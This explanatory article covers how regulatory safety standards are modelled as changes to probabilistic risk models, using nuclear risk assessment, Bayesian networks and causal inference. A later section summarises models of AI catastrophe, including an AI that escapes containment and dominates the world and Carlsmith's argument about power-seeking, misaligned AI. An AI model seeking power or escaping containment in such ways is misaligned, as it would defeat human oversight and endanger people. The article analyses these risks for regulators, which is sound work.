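# Representing regulatory safety standards as interventions in probabilistic risk models

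## What a risk model and a safety standard are

A safety standard is a requirement meant to make accidents rarer or less harmful. It becomes a mandated standard when the law or a regulator obliges firms to meet it. A probabilistic risk model is a set of events, each with a frequency or probability, that an analyst combines to estimate how often some harm will happen. To estimate what a proposed rule would achieve, regulators calculate the risk without the rule (the baseline risk), change the part of the model they expect the rule to affect, and calculate the risk again (the residual risk). Nuclear engineers first used this method on a large scale in the 1970s, calling it probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Regulators of transport and workplaces use simpler versions, and researchers have begun to build such models for artificial intelligence.

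Risk in these models is a product of three factors:

risk = frequency of a triggering event × probability that the sequence runs on to harm × size of the harm

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, gives a simple illustration with cars. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 led to a death. That makes 50,000 deaths a year or, spread over 200 million people, a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000 for each person. It helps to keep the chance that an accident is fatal as a separate factor, because many safety measures act on it. Seat belts, for example, make collisions less deadly without preventing them.

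Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected that the product does not fully describe risk because it treats a likely small accident and an unlikely huge one as the same. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years both average one death a year. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, which an analyst can plot as a curve showing how often damage exceeds each level. Unlike the product, the curve distinguishes a rule that removes frequent small accidents from one that removes a rare catastrophe, even if both save the same number of lives on average.

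### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. In the NRC study's example, the failure is a loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. Those systems need alternating current to run and direct current to switch it on, so losing either one causes the failure. An OR gate joins the two, and their probabilities very nearly add (0.001 and 0.001 give 0.002). Alternating current can come from the outside grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. Both must fail before the current stops, so an AND gate joins them and, if the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. The analyst keeps going down until every branch ends in something with a failure record, such as a pump or a valve. The finished tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the failure at the top. These are a sensible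 place to start measuring and fixing things, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly at the AI-safety organisation SaferAI.

An event tree runs forwards, from a triggering event to its possible outcomes. After a large pipe break in a reactor, the outcome depends on four things: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and the containment building. Each works or fails, which gives sixteen paths. About half of these are impossible because nothing else can run without power, so the analyst removes them. Fault trees supply the failure probabilities for the remaining branches.

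A much smaller event tree starts with a triggering event that occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two safeguards, called barriers, must both fail for the event to lead to harm. The first fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.05.

| Path | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| First barrier holds | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| First fails, second holds | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0095 |
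| Both fail: accident | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The plant has an accident about once in 2,000 years. If an accident kills ten people, the risk is 0.005 deaths a year. The 0.05 is the probability that the second barrier fails when the first has already failed. It equals the second barrier's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent.

A Bayesian network is a way to drop that assumption. It is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. Suppose that maintenance at the plant is poor with probability 0.1, and draw an arrow from maintenance to each barrier. Under poor maintenance the first barrier fails with probability 0.55 and the second with 0.32; under good maintenance the figures are 0.05 and 0.02. On average the barriers still fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05, exactly as before.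 But the chance that both fail is now 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02, which is 0.0185 where it used to be 0.005, and accidents become almost four times as frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. (A regulator who orders better maintenance is setting that variable, which is a different thing from observing it and can need a different calculation.)

The inputs are uncertain because of both chance variation and lack of knowledge. Even if the trigger rate of 0.1 a year is exactly right, any given decade has a 37% chance of no trigger and a 26% chance of two or more, and further study can't change that. Lack of knowledge is different because tests can reduce it. Suppose an analyst thinks the second barrier is equally likely to fail once in a hundred times or nine times in a hundred. The analyst will enter the average, 0.05, and report 0.0005 accidents a year, although the true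 figure is either 0.0001 or 0.0009. Testing the barrier would settle which is right. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and they recommend a probability distribution over each unknown frequency. Touzet and colleagues point out that lack of knowledge is the main kind of uncertainty in AI. There is little accident history, and developers fit their systems to data instead of designing them part by part, so analysts can't work out from a design how the systems fail.

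### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Early estimates of the probability of reactor accidents were unreliable. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history for the NRC, describes a 1960s contractor that estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, saw that these figures could not be right and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

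The commission tried again in 1972. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, whose team spent three years and about four million dollars on the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first full-scale PRA. The team modelled two plants in detail with event trees and fault trees, took most component failure rates from wider industrial experience, and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the hundred reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The study described its risks as "estimated, rather than measured". American commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, but the estimated rate implied only 0.01 melts in that time, so their record provided little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

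Its executive summary was less careful. It compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and meteor strikes, and critics in Congress complained that this gave a false impression of certainty. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the trees were the best tool available. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and the team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. The industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded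 that the results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and were probably quite pessimistic.

The NRC told its staff that they could use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. This is sensible because some errors cancel in a comparison. If the trigger in the small event tree really occurs three times as often as the analyst thinks, every estimated accident frequency is too low by a factor of three, but the estimated percentage reduction from a better second barrier is still right. Errors from missed dependence do not cancel in this way. Suppose a rule removes every failure of the second barrier that happens under good maintenance and none that happens under poor maintenance, so that the barrier fails 36% less often. A model that treats the barriers as independent shows risk falling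 by 36% too, but in the network above it falls by about 5%.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had warned that small coolant leaks mattered more than the large pipe breaks that worried most designers, and the accident involved a small leak. But as Bartel notes, the team had not listed the actual sequence, in which operators misread the plant's state and switched off pumps they needed. No analyst can prove that a list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its frequency from the fact that it has not happened yet. This is logical, but it gives an imprecise estimate when the record is short. Still, the accident helped PRA more than it hurt it. Both major investigations recommended using PRA more widely, according to the NRC's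 policy statement in the Federal Register (1995).

### Four kinds of standard

Many safety rules make no use of probability. In the early years of the Atomic Energy Commission, an advisory committee proposed an exclusion zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor, the radius is five miles. This rule prescribes a physical arrangement, while others prescribe equipment such as a second generator, a relief valve, or a guard on a machine. An inspector can easily check whether such a rule is met, but an analyst has to work out how it affects any probability.

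A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require that the second barrier fail in no more than 2 of every 100 demands. This kind of standard is the easiest to model because the legal limit is already a branch probability, but the figure is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles a real emergency.

Process standards require firms to take certain steps, such as testing, keeping records, reporting incidents or assessing their own risks with models, but do not specify the results they must achieve. Banking regulation requires banks to estimate their risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues report. The effect of these standards depends on what people do with what they find, so any number an analyst enters for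 it is hard to defend.

The last kind of standard caps risk itself, for example at 0.0002 accidents a year, and leaves open how to meet the cap. Touzet and colleagues sketch a version for advanced AI in which regulators would compare developers' modelled risks with preset thresholds. Regulators use the model to measure compliance with a cap, so an error in the model is also an error about who is complying. The NRC's 1979 advice doesn't help here, because a cap requires an absolute figure, not a comparison. That may be one reason regulators rarely rely on caps alone. Touzet and colleagues found fixed requirements alongside probabilistic ones in all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and finance.

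### From legal text to harm

Suppose a regulator orders monthly tests of the second barrier at every large plant. The order can prevent deaths only if it covers the plants where accidents would occur, and it excludes small plants. The covered plants also have to comply, and some may sign the log without running the test. Analysts quantify these two steps as coverage and compliance, and the effect of full compliance as efficacy. Compliance then has to improve practice, which more attention to the equipment does not guarantee. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps failed to work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. If the tests do lead plants to find and fix faults, the second barrier's failure probability in the model falls from 0.05 to, perhaps, 0.02, which reduces the risk from 0.0005 accidents a year to 0.0002.

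Those last two steps contain different kinds of claim. The fall from 0.05 to 0.02 is an assumed reduction, which somebody based on test data, expert opinion or a guess. The 60% fall in accidents is a calculated reduction. It follows from the assumption by arithmetic and is no better supported than the assumption, however large the model. A third kind, an observed reduction, is a fall in something that people have counted, either before and after the rule or with and without it.

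Observing whether a rule reduces rare accidents takes a long time. A hundred plants at the baseline rate would have one accident every twenty years on average. The chance of no accidents in twenty years would be 37% if the rule did nothing and 67% if it worked exactly as hoped, so even an accident-free record would be weak evidence that the rule worked. A fall in accidents may also have other causes. For example, the NRC study noted that cars and aircraft had generally become safer as experience grew. The rule's effect on the barrier itself is easier to observe. Monthly tests at a hundred plants make 1,200 tests a year, with about 60 failures at the old rate and 24 at the new one. A regulator could see that difference within a year if someone had counted the failures before the rule took effect.

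## Where a safety rule enters a risk model

Monthly tests of the second barrier are easy to place in the small event tree because they change the 0.05, but most rules are harder to place. If a regulator requires plants to hire certified operators, the operators may cause fewer triggering events, respond better when the first barrier fails, or get people out of the building sooner. Each effect changes a different number, and the analyst has to choose which to change before recalculating the risk.

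### Changes to the event tree

The table shows four simple changes to the tree. An accident kills ten people except in the last row.

| Change | Calculation | Accidents per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Trigger half as frequent | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 |
| Second barrier fails 2% of the time | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
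| Third barrier, failing 20% of the time | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Accident kills four people | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

Making triggers rarer has an advantage that the risk calculation doesn't capture. It makes every sequence that starts with the trigger less likely, including sequences the analyst never thought of, while a better barrier helps only on paths that run through it. This advantage matters because analysts can miss real accident sequences, as Rasmussen's team missed the one that later happened at Three Mile Island.

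The third barrier gives the lowest accident frequency in the table even though it fails one time in five. It cuts the risk by 80% however good the earlier barriers are, provided that it fails independently of them. But safety equipment can also create new risks. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open. If the new barrier raises the trigger frequency from 0.1 to 0.12, the plant has 0.00012 accidents a year instead of 0.0001. Monthly tests can also add risk. If each test disables the second barrier for seven hours, the barrier is unavailable for about 1% of the year. Its failure probability is then about 0.03 instead of the hoped-for 0.02, and the plant has 0.0003 accidents a year.

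A rule that reduces the harm accidents cause, such as one requiring shelters or evacuation drills, does not change how often accidents happen, so judging it by the number of accidents would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

A ban removes a pathway from the model, but the analyst also has to specify what people will do instead. Suppose that 60% of triggers come from one solvent and the regulator bans it. If plants don't replace the solvent, triggers fall from 0.1 to 0.04 a year and accidents fall to 0.0002 a year. If they switch to a substitute that causes half as many triggers, triggers fall only to 0.07 a year and accidents to 0.00035.

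With a limit on risk, the calculation runs backwards. If the law caps risk at 0.0002 accidents a year, the analyst starts from that figure and works out which plants would meet it. A second barrier that fails 2% of the time would be enough, and so would 0.04 triggers a year with the barriers unchanged. The 60% reduction is an assumption from start to finish, and the model only shows what plants would have to achieve for it to come true. (Some models of AI development put a cap of this kind on the chance of catastrophe per unit of time.)

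Other limits forbid an event altogether, and the analyst sets the probability of its branch to zero. Engineers can justify this if they can show from the design that the event can't happen. Touzet and colleagues argue that the opacity of advanced AI makes such guarantees hard to give, and they call for research into systems whose safety developers could prove.

A rule requiring certified operators affects several numbers at once. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can represent such a rule as a separate variable, called a policy node, with an arrow to everything the rule changes. In the network where maintenance affects both barriers, there are 0.00185 accidents a year. Suppose the rule halves the share of plants with poor maintenance, from 10% to 5%, and also reduces triggers by a fifth, to 0.08 a year. Both barriers then fail together with probability 0.00975, and accidents fall by 58%,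 to 0.08 × 0.00975, or 0.00078 a year. The analyst switches one node and recalculates everything downstream. Side effects are easy to include, because an arrow can raise a probability as well as lower it. The drawback is that a policy node can add many inputs. If a barrier's failure depends on four yes-or-no variables, its table needs 16 probabilities, and an arrow from a yes-or-no policy node doubles that to 32.

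### Setting a variable and observing it

The numbers for those arrows often come from comparing places that have a rule with places that don't, and such comparisons can mislead. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sites are high-hazard, and the regulator has applied a rule to 80% of the high-hazard sites and 20% of the others. Without the rule, the yearly probability of an accident is 0.10 at a high-hazard site and 0.01 elsewhere, and the rule halves both.

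| Sites | Number | Accident probability | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard, regulated | 240 | 0.05 | 12 |
| High-hazard, unregulated | 60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Other, regulated | 140 | 0.005 | 0.7 |
| Other, unregulated | 560 | 0.01 | 5.6 |

The rule halves the risk at every site, yet the expected accident rate is 3.3% at regulated sites (12.7 accidents among 380 sites) and 1.9% at unregulated ones (11.6 among 620). The regulated rate is higher because the regulator started with the dangerous places, so high-hazard sites make up 63% of the regulated group and only 10% of the unregulated group. An analyst who conditions on regulation, meaning that they compare sites with the rule to sites without it, would wrongly conclude that the rule makes accidents more likely.

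To find the rule's effect, the analyst has to keep the mix of sites fixed and change only the rule. With no regulation anywhere, the risk is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 3.7%. With regulation everywhere, it is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.005, or 1.85%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this kind of change, the do-operator. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, starts from a model in which a function determines each variable from its causes and from background factors. Writing do(x) means deleting the function for the variable X, putting the constant x in its place and leaving the rest of the model alone. In the diagram, every arrow pointing into X disappears. Regulation in the example used to depend on a site's hazard class. Once the analyst imposes the rule everywhere it no longer does, so the fact that a site is regulated carries no information about how dangerous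 it is. The difference is clear when the two calculations stand side by side:

P(accident | regulated) = sum over classes of P(accident | regulated, class) × P(class | regulated)

P(accident | do(regulated)) = sum over classes of P(accident | regulated, class) × P(class)

The two lines differ only in their weights. High-hazard sites have a weight of 63% in the upper line, which is their share of regulated sites, and 30% in the lower line, which is their share of all sites.

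When the two probabilities differ, statisticians call the effect confounded. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) illustrates this with aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches last longer. Survey data can therefore show headaches lasting longer at higher doses even if aspirin works. Among people with equally bad headaches, those who take higher doses have shorter headaches.

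Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that ordinary probability can answer causal questions without the do-operator. This has long been disputed. Pearl holds that causal questions require vocabulary that statistics lacks, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has said he finds the added causal structure baffling. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' approach, the analyst describes two worlds, the observed one and one with the intervention, and states what they have in common. This helps regulators whichever notation they prefer, because it makes the main assumption explicit. In the example, the analyst assumes that the 620 unregulated sites would respond to the rule as the 380 regulated ones did. That could be false if the regulator had started with the sites where the rule was easiest to apply.

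The fall from 3.7% to 1.85% is also the difference between regulating no sites and regulating all of them. The rule already covers 380 sites, so the actual risk is 2.43%, and extending the rule to every site would cut it by about a quarter, not a half. Many proposals would extend it to only some of the remaining sites. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an intervention broadly enough to include these cases, as replacing a variable's table of probabilities with a new one, which may depend on different causes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this a soft intervention. For example, regulating all the high-hazard sites and leaving coverage of the others at 20% would bring in 60 more sites and prevent three accidents a year. Regulating the remaining 560 sites as well would prevent another 2.8.

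All of this requires a record of each site's hazard class. Without one, the same accident rates could arise even if the rule had no effect. Suppose the accident probability is 4.4% at high-hazard sites and 1.6% elsewhere, with or without the rule. Regulated sites would still have a rate of 3.3% and unregulated sites 1.9%. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if all models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and match the data give the same size for it. Here they give different sizes, so the effect is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

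Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains the do operator until only observable quantities are left. Other researchers have proved that these rules are complete, meaning that if they can't remove the operator, the effect isn't identifiable from the data and the diagram. A regulator can avoid this problem by first introducing a safety rule at randomly chosen sites. Then nothing influences both which sites have the safety rule and how dangerous they are, so a simple comparison of sites with and without it is fair.

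Analysts also have to be careful with evidence from elsewhere. Pearl describes applying the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, analysts can weight the effect at each age by New York's age distribution. The same method works for the rule. In a country where only 10% of sites are high-hazard, regulating every site would still halve the risk, from 1.9% to 0.95%, but it would prevent about half as many accidents per thousand sites as in the original country.

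*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators set out how each harm arises and where they could intervene, so that they target causes rather than visible correlates. For example, plants with tidy test logs may have fewer accidents, but if diligent managers are the reason for both, ordering other plants to keep tidy logs won't make those plants safer.

### Rules as decisions

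A Bayesian network gives every variable a probability, which is odd for a rule that the regulator will choose. An influence diagram treats the rule as a choice. It adds decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, to a Bayesian network, and often a node that scores the outcomes. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know that fact when choosing. A policy in this setting gives a decision (or probabilities for several decisions) for each set of facts the decision-maker might have, and the best policy has the highest expected score.

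Suppose an accident costs 100 times as much as regulating one site for a year. If the regulator can't tell which sites are high-hazard, the model has no arrow from hazard class to the decision, and the regulator must regulate every site or none. Regulating every site prevents 0.0185 accidents per site, worth 1.85 times the cost of the rule, for a net gain of 0.85. If the regulator can see the hazard class, the best policy is to regulate only the high-hazard sites. Regulating a high-hazard site costs 1 and prevents accidents worth 5, while regulating any other site costs the same and prevents accidents worth only 0.5. The average net gain across all sites is then 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. Knowing the hazard class is worth the difference of 0.35 per site, so a regulator should pay up to that much for inspections that reveal it.

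Another approach, described in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), keeps the ordinary network and adds a switch for each variable that someone might intervene on. The variable depends on its usual causes while the switch is idle, and setting the switch removes every other arrow into the variable. One diagram then represents both the comparison of regulated with unregulated sites and the effect of imposing the rule, which makes the two harder to confuse.

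Regulators rarely control the variable that matters most to them. They can order a test at a plant, but the staff decide how carefully to do it. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring and regulating AI systems over time, therefore puts an intermediate step between the regulator and the outcome. The regulator might restrict access to a dataset, reduce computing resources or replace an AI model with a safer one. These actions change the AI system's setup, which changes the probabilities of what the system does in the next period. *CENTRY* does not represent how the setup produces the behaviour, so someone has to estimate the strength of that link outside the model.

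### Feedback

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. If they did, the variables' probability tables might not multiply into a consistent set of probabilities.

Regulation contains many feedback loops. Failures prompt inspections, which improve maintenance and reduce failures. After a few years with few failures, the regulator may send the inspectors elsewhere, and maintenance gets worse again. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that AI regulators map which loops amplify harm and which dampen it, instead of sorting systems into fixed risk categories.

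The usual solution is a time-sliced network, which has one copy of the variables for each period and arrows from each period to the next. Failed tests this year affect maintenance next year, which affects next year's tests, so the arrows run forwards and never form a cycle.

Suppose that each year 2% of well-maintained plants lapse and 18% of badly maintained ones recover, which keeps the share of badly maintained plants at 10%. A new rule that sends an inspector to a plant after every failed test raises the recovery rate to 38%. The share of badly maintained plants drops to 8% after one year and 6.8% after two, and eventually settles at 5%. With triggers at 0.1 a year, accidents per plant fall from 0.00185 a year to 0.0015, then to 0.00129, and eventually to 0.000975. An analyst who ignored time and entered 5% would get the last figure right but overstate the rule's effect in its first years.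 Someone who checked the results after one year would find that accidents had fallen 19%, not the forecast 47%, and might wrongly conclude that the rule was less effective than expected.

Time slices work only if the periods are short enough that nothing reacts within them, and the modeler has to supply numbers for every arrow between periods. Simulation is more flexible. A program follows individual plants and inspectors through many possible histories, and each plant or inspector can respond to what the others did. This is slow when accidents are rare. At 0.0005 accidents per plant per year, the program has to run about 2,000 plant-years to produce one accident and about 200,000 to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10%. The programmer also has to specify how people react to a rule, often with little data.

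Feedback remains a problem for models of AI risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that current methods can't handle the number of variables or the way they interact over time. Bayesian networks also become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

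### Early models of AI catastrophe

Researchers were drawing fault trees and influence diagrams of AI catastrophe long before they had much data to put into them. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled a scenario in which people build an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than humans and gains the power to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

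- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- somebody builds the initial AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum added five interventions as decision nodes: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Several of these resemble changes to the small event tree. Confinement is a barrier. Review boards can make the trigger rarer by stopping dangerous projects and can require the remaining projects to use containment, so they are a policy node with several arrows. Human enhancement has some arrows that lower the risk and others that raise it, since enhanced people might keep up with an AI or might build an unsafe one. Barrett and Baum also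 saw that review boards would have limited coverage, because a national board can't review foreign projects and may never hear of secret ones.

Each intervention has a separate arrow to every event it could affect. A review board might work well against projects that imitate the brain, which could need large dedicated teams, but badly against an AI that emerged from existing networks. Encouraging safety research affects 30 events in one part of the model, so anyone modeling it there would have to estimate 30 effects.

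In some places Barrett and Baum didn't know whether the tree needed an AND gate or an OR gate, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the initial AI. It should be an AND gate if any one measure would keep the AI safe, since all four would have to fail, and an OR gate if all four are necessary, since a single failure would make the AI unsafe.

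The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate greatly changes both the estimated risk and the estimated effect of a rule. If each of four measures fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance of overall failure is 0.0016 with an AND gate and 0.59 with an OR gate. A rule that halves the failure rate of one measure cuts the overall chance by 50% with the AND gate and by 9% with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version of the gate a probability. That is a reasonable way to include the disagreement, but averaging 0.0016 with 0.59 gives a figure that neither side believes.

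Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the model, for the gates or anything else, because they judged the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Each event either happens or doesn't. The model can therefore show where a review board might reduce the risk, but not by how much.

The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, based on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers how people might develop highly capable AI, how fast it might progress, how it might fail, and what safety research might do about it. The project team implemented the map in software that accepts probabilities, so that it could eventually include numerical estimates.

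Much of the part about interventions was unfinished. The team described its model of safety research as a loose sketch of a few research programmes, partly because it was often unclear how a programme was supposed to reduce risk. The model allowed for the possibility that nobody ever builds highly capable AI, but it did not represent the international coordination that might bring this about, which is one of the most direct things a regulator could attempt.

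In the project's diagrams, an arrow means that information about one variable changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. Historical analogies, for example, inform estimates of how AI will develop, but nobody could slow AI down by changing the analogies. These arrows are fine for forecasting, but to calculate the effect of a rule, an analyst would first have to check which ones are causal.

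*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes an exercise to check whether experts mean the same things by the same words before asking them for probabilities. Participants sort cards bearing AI-safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At that stage the team had tried its methods only internally.

A later part of the project quantified the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* turned these steps into an influence diagram and entered estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities gave a median risk of 9.15%, though the reviewers disagreed widely. In a distribution fitted to their answers, about one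 expert in ten would put the risk above 17%.

None of Carlsmith's six steps is a safety rule, so anyone who wants to test a rule has to decide which steps it changes. If it changes only one, the choice doesn't affect the result, because halving any of the six factors lowers the model's estimate from 9.15% to about 4.6%. The choice matters when a rule affects several steps. Participants in a workshop on the model pointed out, for instance, that detecting misalignment (goals that differ from what the developers intended) would affect whether companies deploy a system, and that the model did not make this link clear. A rule requiring tests for misalignment would depend on that link.

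In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks in minutes instead of weeks. One purpose is to let people evaluate policies under different views of the risk. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect, but even a perfect extraction would reproduce whatever arrows the text implies. Those arrows may not be causal if the author is arguing from evidence to a conclusion. A policy node attached to such a network would still produce a percentage, but that percentage might not estimate the policy's effect.

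## Turning a standard's effect into numbers

Once an analyst knows which part of a model a rule changes, they still have to decide how big the change is. The simplest way is to split the effect into three fractions and multiply them:

residual risk = baseline risk × (1 − coverage × compliance × efficacy)

Suppose a rule on barrier tests applies to 80% of the risk, the covered plants do 90% of what it requires, and full compliance would remove 90% of the covered risk. The rule then cuts total risk by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, which leaves more than a third of the risk even though all three fractions are high.

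Coverage has to be a share of the risk, not of the plants. If the rule covers 80% of plants but the exempt ones are old and dangerous, the covered plants might account for only half the risk. Coverage is then 0.5 and the cut in risk is 40.5%. Compliance also has to be weighted by risk. Suppose 90% of covered plants comply, but the other 10% are the worst run and account for 30% of the covered risk. Compliance is then 0.7, and with coverage back at 80% the cut is 50%. This problem is likely, because the carelessness that causes accidents can also cause non-compliance.

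American air-pollution regulators use this formula with different names for the terms. The National Emissions Collaborative's *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules* multiplies control efficiency (efficacy) by rule effectiveness (roughly, compliance) and rule penetration (coverage). It defines penetration as the share of a category's emissions that comes from facilities subject to the rule, so larger polluters count for more than smaller ones.

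According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Estimating and Applying Rule Effectiveness for Ozone/CO State Implementation Plan*, state plans before 1987 ignored noncompliance and assumed that every rule would always be fully effective. Experience in the 1980s showed that rules were less effective than assumed, so the plans had underestimated emissions and set reduction targets too low. In 1987 the agency proposed a default effectiveness of 80%, based on a survey in which several states estimated how well their own rules worked. States could replace the default with results from inspections or questionnaires.

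The choice between 80% and 100% effectiveness matters most for the best equipment. If a device removes 95% of a pollutant, a rule that is 100% effective leaves 5% of the emissions. At 80% effectiveness, the rule removes 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, and leaves 24%, nearly five times as much. An analyst who uses the 80% figure in a model of accidents should note that it describes routine emissions and that the EPA let states handle rare catastrophic releases separately.

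### Probability, hazard and odds

A "50% cut" can mean several things when the baseline risk is large. Suppose the chance of at least one catastrophe over some period is 75%. Halving that probability gives 37.5%. But a rule that works year after year acts on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate added up over the period is the cumulative hazard, H, and it determines the probability:

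probability of at least one event = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39. Halving H to 0.69 gives a probability of 50%, not 37.5%. If we split the period into two parts with equal hazard, the chance of getting through each part is 50%, so the chance of getting through both is 25%. Halving the hazard throughout has the same effect as removing one part, which leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe.

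Statistical studies often report effects on a third scale, the odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and halving those odds to 1.5 to 1 lowers the probability to 60%.

| Baseline probability | Probability halved | Cumulative hazard halved | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 60% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.005% | 1.01% |

When the risk is 2%, it hardly matters whether a cut is applied to the probability or the hazard, so engineers who work with rare accidents seldom have to think about it. But the 65% cut calculated above would bring a 75% risk down to 26% if applied to the probability, and only to 39% if applied to the hazard. The choice of scale also changes how a result is described. A fall from 75% to 40%, a figure that comes up in modelling a limit on AI risk, is a 47% cut in probability but a 63% cut in cumulative hazard.

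The right scale for a rule's effect depends on how the rule works. A rule that improves barriers or makes triggers rarer reduces the hazard rate for as long as it is in force. Other rules act on something that happens once. If a design either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, and a review before launch catches half of such flaws, the review halves the probability of launching a flawed design.

The length of the period matters too. The hundred plants in the earlier example have a cumulative hazard of 1 over twenty years, and monthly tests cut it by 60%. The chance of at least one accident falls from 63% to 33%, a cut of 48%. Over a hundred years it falls from 99.3% to 86.5%, a cut of 13%, although the tests prevent 60% of accidents in both cases. Reporting the change in the rate is clearer for long periods.

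### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic protection, such as a system that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. Functional safety standards state the effect of a safeguard directly. The most general, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry.

For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the system won't work when something calls on it. One divided by this probability is the risk reduction factor. The second barrier in the small event tree fails 5% of the time, so it has a factor of 20 and lets through one dangerous event in twenty. For systems that run continuously, such as railway signalling, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 divides both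 scales into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

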